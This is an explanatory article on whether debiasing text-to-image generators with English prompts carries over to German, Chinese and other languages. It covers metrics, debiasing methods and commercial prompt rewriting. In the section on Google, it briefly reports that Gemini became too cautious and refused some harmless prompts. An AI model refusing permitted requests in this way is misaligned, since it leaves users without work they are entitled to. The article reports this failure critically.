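# Whether debiasing image generators in English leaves bias in other languages

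## What it means for a bias correction to carry over to another language

An image generator, or text-to-image model, makes a picture from a written description called a prompt. In *Multilingual Text-to-Image Generation Magnifies Gender Stereotypes*, Friedrich, Hämmerl and colleagues (2024) gave one such model, MultiFusion, the same prompt in English and German, asking for a "doctor" and a "Doktor". They also used the same seed, the number that fixes the random noise from which the picture starts. The two pictures were nearly identical, except that the person appeared to be of a different gender.

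The German prompt was worded normally. "Doktor" is a masculine noun and "Doktorin" is the feminine, but German speakers commonly use the masculine for a person whose gender they don't know, which linguists call the generic masculine. English "doctor" has no separate masculine sense, so although "doctor" and "Doktor" are the obvious translations of each other, they aren't quite equivalent.

Debiasing here means any change to a system meant to make its depictions of social groups less skewed or stereotyped. Developers and researchers have done a lot of this work, mostly in English. *BAFIS* (Klassert, Ulges and Fu, 2026) lists five earlier studies of bias in image generators that used only English prompts. Cross-lingual transfer is the effect in one language of a change made or tuned in another. For example, a correction for the English prompt "doctor" transfers to German if it also reduces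 bias in the images generated for "Doktor".

### From prompt to picture

The answer depends partly on where in the system the developer made the change.

The first step, prompt revision, happens only in some products. A language model translates, expands or edits the prompt, as described in OpenAI's *Image generation* documentation.

Next, the software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and how it splits a word can matter a good deal. Friedrich and colleagues found that one model splits "Juristin", a female lawyer, into two tokens, the stem of the masculine "Jurist" and a feminine ending. "Jurist\*in", a newer spelling meant to include everyone, gave the same two tokens with a star in between. The model therefore receives similar input for the inclusive and feminine spellings, and the inclusive one tends to produce at least as many female faces as the plain masculine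 noun.

The text encoder then turns the tokens into an embedding, a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. Developers usually use an encoder already trained on huge amounts of internet data, and often leave it unchanged. Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, that if such an encoder associates "doctor" mainly with men, the bias is present before image generation begins. In the MultiFusion example, the English and German embeddings were presumably similar enough to produce the same portrait but different enough to change the person's gender.

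In the common design, the image model starts from random noise and removes it over many steps, with the embedding steering each step. The model can also exaggerate a skew in its training data. Smith and colleagues cite a case where "engineer" gave about 10% women, against 25% in the training set. The general size of this effect is less clear. *Beyond Content* (Saeed, Raza and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of the effect for Stable Diffusion, a widely used open model, that fell from 12.57% to 4.35% after allowing for shifts in distribution.

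The last stage, at least in commercial products, is an output filter. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a monitoring model that checks each finished image and blocks it if it violates policy. A filter like this is poorly suited to correcting a skew because it checks images one at a time, and a skew toward male doctors, for example, is visible only across many images.

Some newer systems may not have a separate text encoder that a researcher could take out and repair. In 2025, for example, OpenAI built image generation into its general-purpose GPT-4o model, and *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes it as "embedded natively".

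Smith and colleagues identify four points where people apply corrections. Developers or users can add words to the prompt ("female doctor"), retrain some of the model's weights, shift the embedding, or steer the noise removal while it runs. The choice affects whether a correction carries over to other languages. A rule triggered by the English word "doctor" will do nothing for "Doktor" unless the system translates the prompt first. A change to the image model acts after the prompt has been converted into an embedding, so it could also work in languages whose embeddings are close to the English ones.

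### Skewed compared with what?

To measure bias, researchers generate many images for a prompt, sort the people in them into groups, and compare the shares with a target. Bias in this sense is a skew against a chosen target. (Smith and colleagues would keep "bias" for the raw disparity and use "fairness" once a target comes in, but they find that the literature often mixes the two.)

The people in generated images don't exist, so "gender" here means perceived gender, judged from appearance, as *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) explains. Only 6 of the 36 papers it reviewed covered more than two genders. Software usually sorts the images, and does so reasonably well. When Friedrich and colleagues checked their classifier against human labels on 250 generated images, the two agreed 93.2% of the time.

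Choosing the target is harder. Friedrich and colleagues aim for half women and half men in every occupation. They concede that no single reference distribution is correct, but defend equal shares as a reasonable choice for a general-purpose model used worldwide.

The main alternative to equal shares as a benchmark is the actual workforce, and switching to it can reverse the conclusion about bias. Klassert and colleagues ran five image generators on prompts for 151 occupations in English and German. For German prompts in the technical and engineering category, about 66% of the faces were male. That is a clear skew towards men relative to equal shares, but four of the five models drew fewer men than the sector employs according to German employment statistics. The comparison is rough because the official job categories don't line up well with the 151 occupations, but even with better data,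 the conclusion could still depend on the benchmark.

A workforce target is especially hard to apply across several languages. A prompt in Spanish may come from Madrid or Mexico City, which have different labour markets, so the language alone doesn't determine the target. A perfect correction would also produce different shares in different languages, so a gap between English and German might be the right result. With equal shares as the target, any gap means that at least one language has missed it. Equal shares are therefore a much easier target for studying transfer, whatever their merits as an ideal.

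A third option is to let the user choose the target. Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, built a system in which the user picks equal shares, national or global statistics, or a distribution of their own. A language model looks up the figures and writes variants of the prompt, such as "a doctor with dark skin", and the system generates images from each variant in the chosen proportions. They test whether the images move towards the user's target, and decline to say which target is correct.

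A debiased model should still draw a male doctor when a user asks for one. *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (2026) reports that many debiasing methods overcorrect. It gives the example of Stable Diffusion, which draws mostly male doctors by default but, after debiasing, often struggles to draw one even when the prompt explicitly asks for it. Such a model could still get a perfect score against equal shares if it were tested only with neutral prompts.

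Smith and colleagues criticize papers in this field for leaving their targets "largely undefended". Few of these papers specify in advance how close to the target is close enough. The criticism is fair, and it also applies to much of the evidence on other languages.

### Mean absolute deviation

The usual score is the mean absolute deviation, or MAD. It is the average distance between the share of one gender in the images and the target share. For *n* prompts, with *p* the share of women for each prompt and *t* the target:

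MAD = (|p₁ − t| + |p₂ − t| + … + |pₙ − t|) / n

Suppose women make up 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 of the images for three occupations, and the target is 0.5. The deviations are 0.4, 0 and 0.4, so their average, the MAD, is about 0.27. But the average share of women is 0.5, so someone who only counted faces over the whole set would call this model balanced, even though 90% of its images show men for one occupation and women for another.

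This happens with real models. Friedrich and colleagues also averaged the deviations with their plus and minus signs kept, and the result was near zero almost every time. They left those averages out of the paper because they thought they would mislead readers.

MAD ignores the direction of a bias, so a correction that moves an occupation from 10% women to 90% women leaves the deviation at 0.4. Chance also keeps MAD above zero in practice, and the effect can be large. Klassert and colleagues report that DALL-E 3, an OpenAI model, drew men and women about equally often overall and still had a MAD of 0.195. That looks like a real case of the three occupations above, but they generated only four images per prompt, and the share of heads in four tosses of a fair coin is, on average, 0.19 away from one half. If they scored each prompt separately, then for prompts that show a single person the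 DALL-E 3 figure is about what chance alone would give. They do compare the models with a "random" baseline, but it assumes far less scatter than four images produce. With 100 images per prompt, the number that Friedrich and colleagues used, chance alone would give only about 0.04.

### Four numbers

To find out whether a correction carried over, a researcher needs to measure bias in both English and the other language, before and after the correction.

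In an invented example, a developer debiases a generator using English prompts, and the English MAD falls from 0.35 to 0.10 while the German MAD falls from 0.38 to 0.30. The German fall of 0.08 is about a third of the English fall of 0.25. Each fall can also be expressed as a percentage of its starting value, which is how *Bias Beyond English* (2025) scores corrections in text-only language models. English then improves by 71% and German by 21%. By either measure, the correction partly carried over to German.

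The prompts have to mean the same thing in both languages. Native speakers who checked Friedrich and colleagues' machine translations corrected about one in ten. For example, "groundskeeper" had been translated as "Hausmeister", which is closer to "janitor". The pictures also have to keep showing what the prompt asked for. Friedrich and colleagues found *low* MAD scores in languages a model had not been trained on, probably because the model did not understand the prompt and drew more or less random people.

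Researchers have tested bias corrections across languages in text-only models for some years. *Investigating Bias in Multilingual Language Models* (Reusens, Borchert and colleagues, 2023), for example, did this for English, French, German and Dutch. Papers on image generators tend to test only in English. *Fully Unsupervised Self-debiasing of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that its method cut a measure of gender discrepancy from 0.317 to 0.015. But it used English prompts such as "a photo of a person", so the result doesn't show whether the correction works for prompts in other languages, such as German. According to *SoS* (2026), research on how a prompt's language biases image generators is still limited.

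A fair number of studies do compare languages in a finished model. They measure only the two "after" numbers out of the four. The table shows why those two aren't enough to establish that a correction failed to transfer. All of its figures are invented, and the first row is the example from above.

| What happened | English MAD, before → after | German MAD, before → after | German gain as a share of the English gain |
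| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Partial transfer | 0.35 → 0.10 | 0.38 → 0.30 | about a third |
| No transfer | 0.35 → 0.10 | 0.30 → 0.30 | none |
| Full transfer | 0.25 → 0.10 | 0.45 → 0.30 | all of it |

Every row ends with English at 0.10 and German at 0.30. Testing only the finished model would therefore show the same gap in all three cases, including the one where German speakers got the full benefit but started from a worse score. A final score of 0.10 in both languages wouldn't show that the correction carried over either, because German might have started at 0.10.

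Saeed and colleagues suspect that debiasing in English failed to carry over to Chinese. They collected 200 nouns whose grammatical gender runs against the stereotype, such as the French "une sentinelle", a feminine noun for a guard. They put these nouns into prompts in five languages with grammatical gender, and used English and Chinese translations of the same prompts for comparison. Feminine nouns raised the share of women by only 3 percentage points over the English prompts, but by 18 points over the Chinese ones. They think this is because debiasing work has concentrated on English and had already raised the number of women there, while Chinese got much less attention. They add that their data cannot prove this.

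Their results for the separate models make the idea more plausible. For the translations of the feminine nouns, averaged over the five word lists, DALL-E 3 drew about 51% men when prompted in English and about 81% when prompted in Chinese. Flux Pro 1.1, from Black Forest Labs, showed almost no gap, with 78% in English and 76% in Chinese. This is roughly the pattern one would expect if OpenAI had corrected its model in English and the correction had not reached Chinese. But the same pattern would appear if DALL-E 3 had learned from Chinese captions with more men in them, or if it had drawn more men in Chinese from the start and the correction had helped both languages equally. Telling these explanations apart would require running the same prompts through DALL-E 3 as it was before any correction.

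## Debiasing methods and what ties each to English

Outsiders can't run DALL-E 3 as it was before any correction. Researchers who publish debiasing methods usually start from an open model such as Stable Diffusion, so they can run it both before and after the correction. To measure bias at both stages in another language as well as English, they would only need to translate their prompts and use a model that understands the translations. So far, they have mostly measured it only in English.

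Without such tests, the best guide to how a method will perform in other languages is how it works. Every method uses some English, such as a list of occupations, a prompt template or a pair of phrases like "a male person" and "a female person". Some methods use it only while the developer is building the correction. Others use it again every time a user types a prompt, and these are the most likely to fail on a non-English prompt such as "Doktor".

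### Guidance during generation

Most image generators already steer the noise removal with a technique called classifier-free guidance. At each step the image model predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt and once without it, and exaggerates the difference:

noise estimate = N(no prompt) + α × (N(prompt) − N(no prompt))

Here N is the model's prediction, and α, a number above 1, sets how closely the picture follows the prompt. *Fair Diffusion* (2023) leaves the model's weights unchanged and adds a further pull towards a written fairness instruction, so the picture moves towards both "a photo of a firefighter" and, for instance, "female". According to Smith and colleagues, the method chooses the attribute at random whenever it detects a neutral profession. The pulls towards men and women should therefore balance over many images.

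The method involves English in two places, the detection of the profession and the instruction. Detection will miss "Doktor" if it relies on an English word list. The instruction is less of a problem because it is separate from the user's prompt, so a developer could translate it or combine the English version with a German prompt.

Friedrich and colleagues tried *Fair Diffusion* on multilingual models after finding that rewording prompts neutrally was not enough. They report that alternatives to rewording, including *Fair Diffusion*, showed "substantially greater effectiveness", but they give no numbers. They also don't say which of their five models they used, or whether they applied the method in all nine of their languages or only in English. Four of the researchers also helped develop *Fair Diffusion*.

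Even with numbers, the meaning of the results would depend on the language of the instructions. If the researchers wrote a separate instruction in each language, they made nine corrections, and the result shows that the method works in those languages. Testing whether an English correction carries over would require combining an English instruction with a prompt in another language, such as Spanish. It is quite plausible that separate instructions work, because guidance needs models to respond to gender words, and they do so outside English. When Friedrich and colleagues used explicitly feminine nouns, such as the German "Studentin" for a female student, the models drew women almost every time.

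How well the method works in English is also unclear. *LightFair* (2025), which presents a competing method, tested it on Stable Diffusion v1.5, an older open model, and found the results slightly more biased. Bias-O, a score that is 0 when both genders appear equally often, rose from 0.73 to 0.79. In *FAIRFLOW*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested it on the newer Stable Diffusion 3, where it balanced gender better than any other method they tried, including their own, but a standard image-quality score fell from 0.749 to 0.484. They describe the version they tested as adding instructions to the prompt, so it may not be the same method.

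### Repairs to the text embedding

The method in *LightFair* changes the text encoder. Stable Diffusion v1.5 uses the one from CLIP, an OpenAI model that embeds texts and images in the same space, so the distance between a phrase and a set of pictures can be measured. "CEO" lies closer to pictures of men, and "nurse" closer to pictures of women. For 80 occupations, the researchers compared the distances to pictures of men and of women, and generated 500 images per occupation. The more unequal the distances, the more skewed the images tended to be.

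To correct "doctor", they generate pictures of male doctors and of female doctors and average the embeddings of each group. They then train a small set of added weights in the text encoder until the neutral phrase is equally far from both averages. With two genders, the main part of the training loss reduces to:

loss = ½ × | distance("doctor", male doctors) − distance("doctor", female doctors) |

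Two further terms keep the image quality similar for both genders and stop the phrase from drifting away from pictures of doctors altogether.

The phrases are in English and follow the template "Photo portrait of a/an {occupation}, a person". The pictures aren't tied to any language, so a developer with a multilingual encoder could use them to move "Doktor" to the midpoint too, with some extra training. The published method directly moves only the English phrases, so any shift in "Doktor" is a side effect of the changed weights.

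*LightFair* also tests whether its correction transfers to other English prompts. Bias-O fell from 0.73 to 0.30 on the training template, but only from 0.61 to 0.48 on 30 occupation prompts taken from a collection of real image captions. The second drop is less than a third of the first. The comparison is rough because results varied widely on the caption prompts, and some of those prompts may have hinted at a gender. Still, a correction that loses much of its effect when the English wording changes doesn't look promising for German.

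Fu, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *FairImagen*, leave the encoder alone and alter the embedding after it comes out. They begin with a small set of English prompts labelled by group, such as "a lady playing computer", and embed them. They then look for a set of directions, P, that keeps the content of the prompts but little of what distinguishes the groups:

minimize −Tr(PᵀΣP) + λ‖BP‖²

Σ describes how the training embeddings vary, and B holds the average direction of each group. The first term is lowest when P keeps most of the variation, the second is lowest when P keeps little of the group information, and λ balances them. When a user enters a prompt with embedding *e*, the system replaces it with PPᵀ*e*, which projects it onto the directions P kept. It then adds random noise along the gender direction, because the faces could otherwise be ambiguous.

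This method needs English only while the developer is building it. Afterwards the same projection applies to every embedding, whatever language the user wrote in, which is an advantage for transfer. However, P keeps directions that matter in the English training prompts, and a German prompt may carry some of its meaning in other directions, which the projection would discard. The German pictures might then be fairer but fit the prompt less well.

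In the same paper, a simpler method, naming each gender in an equal share of the prompts, did better than all the embedding methods. It scored 0.732 on a scale where 1 means perfect balance, compared with 0.560 for the projection. Adding "Please avoid gender bias." to the prompts scored 0.292, compared with 0.167 for the uncorrected model.

### Edits to a single concept

In the older Stable Diffusion models, the image model receives the text embedding through cross-attention layers. A developer can edit the weights of those layers to change how "nurse" affects the picture. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (2023) does this with a closed-form update, which calculates the new weights directly instead of training them. The paper tested the edits on occupations from WinoBias, an English data set. On its measure of deviation from equal shares, "secretary" fell from 0.88 to 0.10 and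 "teacher" from 0.42 to 0.06. "Nurse" was harder to debias and fell from 0.99 to 0.39.

*Editing Massive Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) describes a related method. It computes what the model associates with "male [profession]" and "female [profession]", takes a weighted average, and attaches the result to the plain name of the profession. The method is tied to English because the list of professions it needs and its words for "male" and "female" are in English.

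Both methods change the model's weights, so an edit can spill over to other texts with similar embeddings. In one example, an edit to what the model draws for "Vincent van Gogh" also took effect for misspelled versions of the name. An edit made in English could reach translated prompts in the same way, though a translation usually differs from the original text more than a misspelling does.

The same spillover can cause harm. *MIST* (2024) warns that an edit meant to produce more female CEOs may also push "teacher", which already leans female, further towards women. Its method uses a special token at the end of the prompt to keep edits separate. That is sensible in English, but an edit to "doctor" would also rely on spillover to reach "Doktor", so a more precise method may transfer less to other languages.

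### Fine-tuning

In *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, Shen, Du and colleagues (2023) generate a batch of images, compare the mix of people in them with a target distribution, and adjust the model to reduce the difference. In one example, they aimed for 75% young and 25% old people while balancing gender and race.

In one study, training only five "soft tokens" substantially reduced gender bias. Soft tokens are learned lists of numbers that go into the prompt like extra words. They belong to no language, so a system could add them to a German prompt just as easily. But they were trained alongside English occupation words, so their effect next to "Krankenschwester", the traditional German word for a female nurse, is hard to predict.

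Jiang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FairGen*, use small adapters, sets of added weights in the cross-attention layers, with one adapter for "male" and another for "female". To train the female one, they take the frozen model's noise prediction for a group such as "CEO" and shift it towards its prediction for "female":

training target = N("CEO") + η × (N("female") − N("CEO"))

The number η sets the size of the shift. For each image, the system picks an adapter at random, with probabilities that match the target. In a small demonstration with "A photo of a worker", the images went from 13 men and 2 women to 8 men and 7 women.

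In this method, the developer can also replace "CEO" with an empty text so that the adapter applies to all groups. Training then uses no English occupation, only the words for the genders. The system picks the adapter at random, so it doesn't need to recognize the user's prompt. This kind of fine-tuning therefore seems the most likely to carry over to other languages, if any does, although the demonstration above was in English.

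### Methods for newer image models

Newer open models such as FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3 process text and image tokens together in the same layers. They have no separate cross-attention layers to edit, so many older methods don't fit them. Chen and colleagues first looked for the layers that determine gender. They ran two prompts with the same occupation but different genders, starting from the same noise, and copied the output of one layer from one run into the other. A layer mattered if this made the picture more like the other prompt's picture. Only a few layers did, including four in FLUX.1-dev.

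For each of these layers they learn a steering vector *c*, again from pairs of English prompts. While the model generates a picture, the system adds the vector to the image features *h*:

new *h* = *h* + α*c*

The method then scales the result back to the original length of *h*. It does this only early in the generation and leaves the text features unchanged. The proportions depend on which vector it applies and how often, so after training, this method doesn't need English either. It uses a strength α of 7.0 for gender on FLUX.1-dev, but a value that suits English prompts may be too weak for a language in which the model is more biased towards men.

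Their analysis also raises a problem for repairs to the text embedding. In Stable Diffusion 3, the features of a neutral prompt soon drifted towards the stereotype during generation. They think the emerging picture was influencing the text features, which is possible when both share the same layers. If so, even a neutral embedding for "Doktor" might not stay neutral during generation.

*Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization* (Kim, Kim and Baik, 2026) uses CLIP to steer the gender of the people in generated images. The system first makes a quick preview for each seed, ranks the previews by how male or female CLIP rates them, and assigns half of the seeds to each gender. While generating the final image, it repeatedly estimates the finished picture, uses CLIP to compare that estimate with "a male person" and "a female person", and adjusts the text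 embedding to bring the picture closer to its assigned gender. A second comparison, between the picture and the user's prompt, helps ensure that a prompt for a doctor still produces a doctor. An image takes about 37 seconds to generate instead of 3.

The gender phrases are English, but CLIP compares them only with the picture, so the comparison works the same way whether the user wrote "doctor" or "Doktor". The check on the occupation does use the prompt, which an English-only CLIP model might misinterpret. When Kim and colleagues removed both that check and the limit on how far the embedding may move, Bias-O barely changed, from 0.25 to 0.27, but the pictures matched their prompts less well. In a language that CLIP handles badly, the method would therefore probably balance gender more reliably than it preserves the occupation.

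### How solid the English gains are

The table gives the main published results for gender. It doesn't rank the methods because the results use different metrics. Lower Bias-O scores and higher fairness scores are better.

| Method | Image model | English test | Before → after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *LightFair* | Stable Diffusion v1.5 | 100 images per prompt, five runs | Bias-O 0.73 → 0.30 |
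| Fu and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 3 | 100 occupations, 12 images each | fairness 0.167 → 0.560 |
| Chen and colleagues | FLUX.1-dev | 100 occupations, 6 images each | fairness 0.084 → 0.600 |
| Kim and colleagues | Stable Diffusion v2.1 | 6 occupations, 100 images each, five runs | Bias-O 0.85 → 0.26 |

If the researchers scored each occupation separately, as the very low starting values suggest, the fairness score equals 1 minus twice the MAD. Chen and colleagues would then have cut the MAD from 0.46 to 0.20. With only six images per occupation, a model that generated men and women with equal probability would still have a MAD of about 0.16, so they would have removed most of the MAD above the level expected by chance.

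The gains often shrink when other researchers run the method. Chen and colleagues tested the projection of Fu and colleagues on Stable Diffusion 3 in much the same way and found that fairness rose only from 0.113 to 0.173. In the tests in *LightFair*, the edits from *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* didn't reduce gender bias on Stable Diffusion v1.5, where Bias-O rose from 0.73 to 0.78, though they reduced racial bias somewhat. The fine-tuning by Shen and colleagues did better, lowering the gender score to 0.38. The original results may overstate the gains, but these reruns may understate them, because researchers have little reason to tune a rival's method carefully.

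If an edit does not reduce gender bias in English, it has no benefit that could transfer to other languages, so a poor result in German would be little evidence of a language effect.

Kim and colleagues also tried a different English template, "a photo of a {profession}", and report that Bias-O fell from 0.73 to 0.19. The 0.73 figure looks like a mistake, because the whole row of results for the model before debiasing, supposedly Stable Diffusion v2.1 with the new template, is identical to their row for v1.5 in the main comparison. The debiased model's score of 0.19 is still low, but the size of the improvement is unknown.

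All the tests in the table used English prompts. The papers report whether their methods still work with a different template, attribute or image model, but not with a different language. One reason may be that early image generators, as Friedrich and colleagues note, relied on text encoders that supported only English. A German test of Stable Diffusion v1.5 would therefore mostly show that the model can't interpret German.

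Multilingual models have existed for some years, however. AltDiffusion officially supports eight languages, and Friedrich and colleagues have published their prompts and code. Applying one of these corrections to it in English and running the prompts before and after would be a fairly modest project. (Commercial models are another matter: they put the cost of running their full set on DALL-E 3 and Imagen 3 at more than $30,000.)

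### If "doctor" and "Doktor" have close embeddings

The prediction here for such a test comes from the formulas, not from experimental results. It assumes a multilingual generator that draws a doctor for both words.

The edits to a single concept are the simplest case. Let *c* be the embedding of "doctor" and *c′* the embedding of "Doktor". Suppose a developer makes the smallest possible change to a layer's weights that shifts its output for *c* by some amount δ. The shift for *c′* is then:

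shift for "Doktor" = δ × (*c* · *c′*) / (*c* · *c*)

If the embeddings of the English word and its translation have the same length, the fraction of the correction that carries over is their cosine similarity, a measure of closeness. At a similarity of 0.9, "Doktor" gets 90% of the correction, and at 0.2 it gets 20%. Real methods edit many concepts at once and may protect others, so they won't follow this formula exactly. Still, close translations should share most of a concept edit, and distant ones should keep nearly all of their old bias. Retraining the text encoder on English phrases probably has a similar effect, though no simple formula describes it.

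Even a large shared correction may leave the German images skewed. On a scale where 0 means equal shares of men and women and higher numbers mean more men, "doctor" might sit at 1 and "Doktor", which is grammatically masculine, at 1.5. An edit that moves both down by 1 would put English at 0 and German at 0.5, so "Doktor" would still produce more men than women. The two embeddings could be very close overall and still differ in gender, since that is the main difference between the words.

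A projection like that of Fu and colleagues would avoid this problem because it removes the gender component whatever its size, so both words end up near 0. It requires gender to lie along the same direction in both languages, but translations don't have to be close to each other. Suppose every German embedding were the English one plus a large fixed offset. "Doktor" would then be far from "doctor", and a concept edit might miss it. But the step from "Doktor" to "Doktorin" would point the same way as the step from "male doctor" to "female doctor", so the projection could still work. If German gender points in some other direction, the projection leaves it in place, even for words that are close to their translations.

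The projection could also remove too much. A German user who types "Doktorin" is asking for a woman, and the word's feminine meaning lies partly along the direction that the projection removes. Fu and colleagues found that "the Pope" and "a middle ages blacksmith" still produced mostly men after the correction, so some gender information survives. It is hard to say whether a single feminine ending would carry enough of it to produce a woman.

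Whether the two words are close should matter much less for the steering vectors of Chen and colleagues and the adapters of Jiang and colleagues, because these methods push the image in a chosen direction regardless of the prompt. A push strong enough to decide the gender by itself should bring every language near the target, but with a weaker push, each language's original skew will still show.

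## Prompt translation and rewriting in commercial systems

The predictions for "Doktor" assumed that the image model receives the German word. But according to AIhub's *An AI image generator for non-English speakers* (2026), many image generators translate non-English prompts into English before making the picture. If a product turns "Doktor" into "doctor", the text encoder receives only the English word, so it no longer matters how close the two words' embeddings are.

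Translating prompts into English before generating images is the strongest case for saying that debiasing in English is enough. A developer corrects one language and the correction applies to all the others, including languages for which nobody has compiled a list of occupations. Translation could even prevent German grammatical gender from affecting the image. If the translator takes "Doktor" as a generic masculine and writes "doctor", the image model never receives the masculine form.

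Correcting the English text also works fairly well. In tests by Fu and colleagues, naming each gender in an equal share of the prompts beat the methods that change the embedding. In *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators* (2025), language models rewrote job prompts for Stable Diffusion 3.5, and the share of people of colour in the images rose from 25.4% to around 55% with most of the language models. Before the rewriting, nine jobs leaned towards men and five towards women. After it, the number of prompts that still produced no images of the less common gender was one with ChatGPT, zero with Claude and seven with Llama.

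The argument holds only if the product translates every prompt and the English version leaves unspecified whatever the user left unspecified.

### What OpenAI and Google changed

In 2022 OpenAI announced a technique for its image generator DALL-E 2 in *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*. The technique applies "at the system level" when a prompt describes a person without specifying race or gender, as in "firefighter". In internal evaluations, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds with the technique than without it.

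The post didn't say what the technique was, but users soon worked it out. New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'* (2022) reports that Richard Zhang of Adobe Research entered the unfinished prompt "a person holding a sign that says", and DALL-E 2 drew a Black woman holding a sign that read "BLACK". A similar prompt for pixel art produced a woman with a sign that read "FEMALE". An OpenAI spokesperson then told the magazine that the system added a race and gender to "underspecified" prompts, "with weights based on the world's population".

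The rule adds words only if the prompt leaves gender or race open. That check depends on the language of the prompt, and OpenAI's post doesn't mention languages. If the check looked only for English words such as "woman", a German prompt for a "Feuerwehrfrau" (a female firefighter) might have been treated as leaving gender open and had the word "male" added.

OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes how GPT-4 turns the user's request in ChatGPT into a prompt for the image model. In an early trial, the people in the images were mostly white, young and female, so OpenAI tuned the instructions to make GPT-4 describe people more diversely when the request left this open. A second rewriting step did better in OpenAI's tests, but the company left it out to keep the system fast and simple. An instruction like this should suit other languages better than a list of English words, because GPT-4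 can usually tell whether a German prompt states a gender. But the system card's section on bias doesn't mention languages either. OpenAI does acknowledge that rewriting can change what a prompt means, and that early versions sometimes added people to scenes that had none.

Google has disclosed less. In February 2024 it paused the generation of people in its Gemini app, three weeks after launching the feature. Raghavan (2024), a Google senior vice president, wrote in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that the company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, but that the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", such as requests about particular historical settings. Gemini had also become too cautious and refused some harmless prompts. Raghavan doesn't explain how the tuning worked or whether it added words to prompts. He gives Google's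 worldwide users as a reason for wanting variety but doesn't mention their languages.

The Gemini failure matters for translation because some prompts should not be corrected, and translation can remove the words that identify them. A German user might ask for "Trümmerfrauen", the women who cleared rubble from German cities after the Second World War. If this is translated as "people clearing rubble", the prompt no longer specifies the gender or the period, so nothing in it indicates that the correction shouldn't apply.

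The corrections in current products don't produce an even mix of people. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) analysed 3,200 images that GPT Image 1.5 and Gemini Flash 2.5 Image made from four neutral prompts. Both systems' images were still skewed, sometimes in opposite directions.

### Which systems translate into English

The best evidence on translation comes from Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*. They built WORLDVIEW, a benchmark of everyday scenes that starts with 280 English prompts naming no place, such as "a living room", across 14 topics from housing to policing. Each prompt also has 31 versions that pair a language with a place, such as "a living room in Italy" in Italian, for a total of 8,960 prompts in 15 languages. Google Translate produced the translations, and native speakers checked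 them.

They sent these to three systems that return the revised prompt along with the image: DALL-E 3 in January 2025, Google's Imagen 4 in March 2026 and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 in April 2026. DALL-E 3 and Imagen 4 returned every revised prompt in English, so the first part of the argument holds for them. GPT-Image-1.5 returned 52.6% in other languages. That figure seems to cover all the revised prompts, including about 1,400 whose originals were in English. If those stayed in English, the system left about 62% of the other prompts untranslated. The share ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the language, the place and the topic.

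The exact percentage may not apply to ChatGPT. GPT-Image lets a developer choose the language model that revises the prompts, and the team chose a small one, gpt-5.4-nano. They also put the English phrase "Generate an image of this:" in front of every prompt, which may have made the model more likely to use English. Even so, a developer can't assume that every prompt is rewritten in English.

A correction could still work on an untranslated prompt if it is a general instruction to the language model. But a model revising a prompt in German has to choose between the masculine "Arzt" and the feminine "Ärztin" for a doctor, which English doesn't require. *ConGA* (2026) tested two language models on translating English sentences about people of unstated gender into a language that marks gender. Both chose masculine forms far more often than feminine ones. A model that revises prompts in German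 might well do the same.

### What the revision adds

Urman and colleagues were studying cultural stereotypes, not gender. Their first measure, the markedness score, shows how far the revised prompt for a place differs in meaning from the revised prompt for the same scene with no place:

markedness = 1 − similarity(revised prompt with no place, revised prompt with a place)

The score is based on the cosine similarity of the two texts' embeddings, and a score of 0 means that naming the place changed nothing. The United States had the lowest scores, from 0.21 to 0.31 depending on the system, followed by the United Kingdom, from 0.24 to 0.35. Finland, with prompts in Finnish, had the highest, up to 0.47 with DALL-E 3. The scores show that all three systems treat an unspecified place as something close to the United States. A high score isn't a fault in itself, since a living room in Finland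 should look different from one in Texas.

The flattening score measures whether a system keeps inserting the same few words for a place, whatever the topic. It relies on TF-IDF, a standard measure that is high for words that appear often for one place and rarely for the others:

flattening = (prevalence + spread) / 2

Prevalence is the share of the inserted vocabulary that is distinctive for the place. Spread is the share of prompts that received at least one of the place's ten most distinctive words. Finland scored highest, at 0.55 with prompts in Swedish on GPT-Image, and Switzerland scored above 0.48 in German, French and Italian on all three systems. For these places, at least one of the top ten words, such as "snow", "alpine" and "chalet", appeared in 77% to 96% of the prompts, even those about politics or advertising. The systems also added pyramids to prompts for Egypt and sombreros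 to prompts for Mexico.

The ranking by flattening is less solid than the examples. Urman and colleagues write that a place should count as flattened only if both prevalence and spread are high, and that they took the ordinary average to penalize an imbalance, but the ordinary average doesn't do this. A place with a prevalence of 0.18 and a spread of 0.90 scores 0.54, the same as a place with 0.54 on both. The geometric mean would penalize the imbalance, giving 0.40. Finland and Switzerland have low prevalence and very high spread, so they might rank lower under a score that penalized imbalance, though it is still odd that nearly every Finnish picture has snow.

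To find out whether the revision changes the images, they gave prompts revised by GPT-Image to two open image models that don't revise prompts, SDXL Lightning and Flux 2 Dev. They also gave these models the original prompts, kept all other settings the same, and had a vision-language model describe the pictures. With Flux, the word "jack", as in Union Jack, appeared in 12% of the descriptions for the United Kingdom with the original prompts and 40% with the revised ones. For Australia, "desert" went from 0% to 14%. Markedness rose significantly in all four places tested with Flux and in three of the four with SDXL. The exception was India, where SDXL's pictures were already strongly marked without revision.

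Flattening in the pictures also rose, from 0.75 to 0.86 with SDXL and from 0.85 to 0.98 with Flux. These scores aren't on the same scale as the text scores. They are probably sums of two shares rather than averages, because the United Kingdom scored 1.29 with Flux and an average of two shares can't exceed 1.

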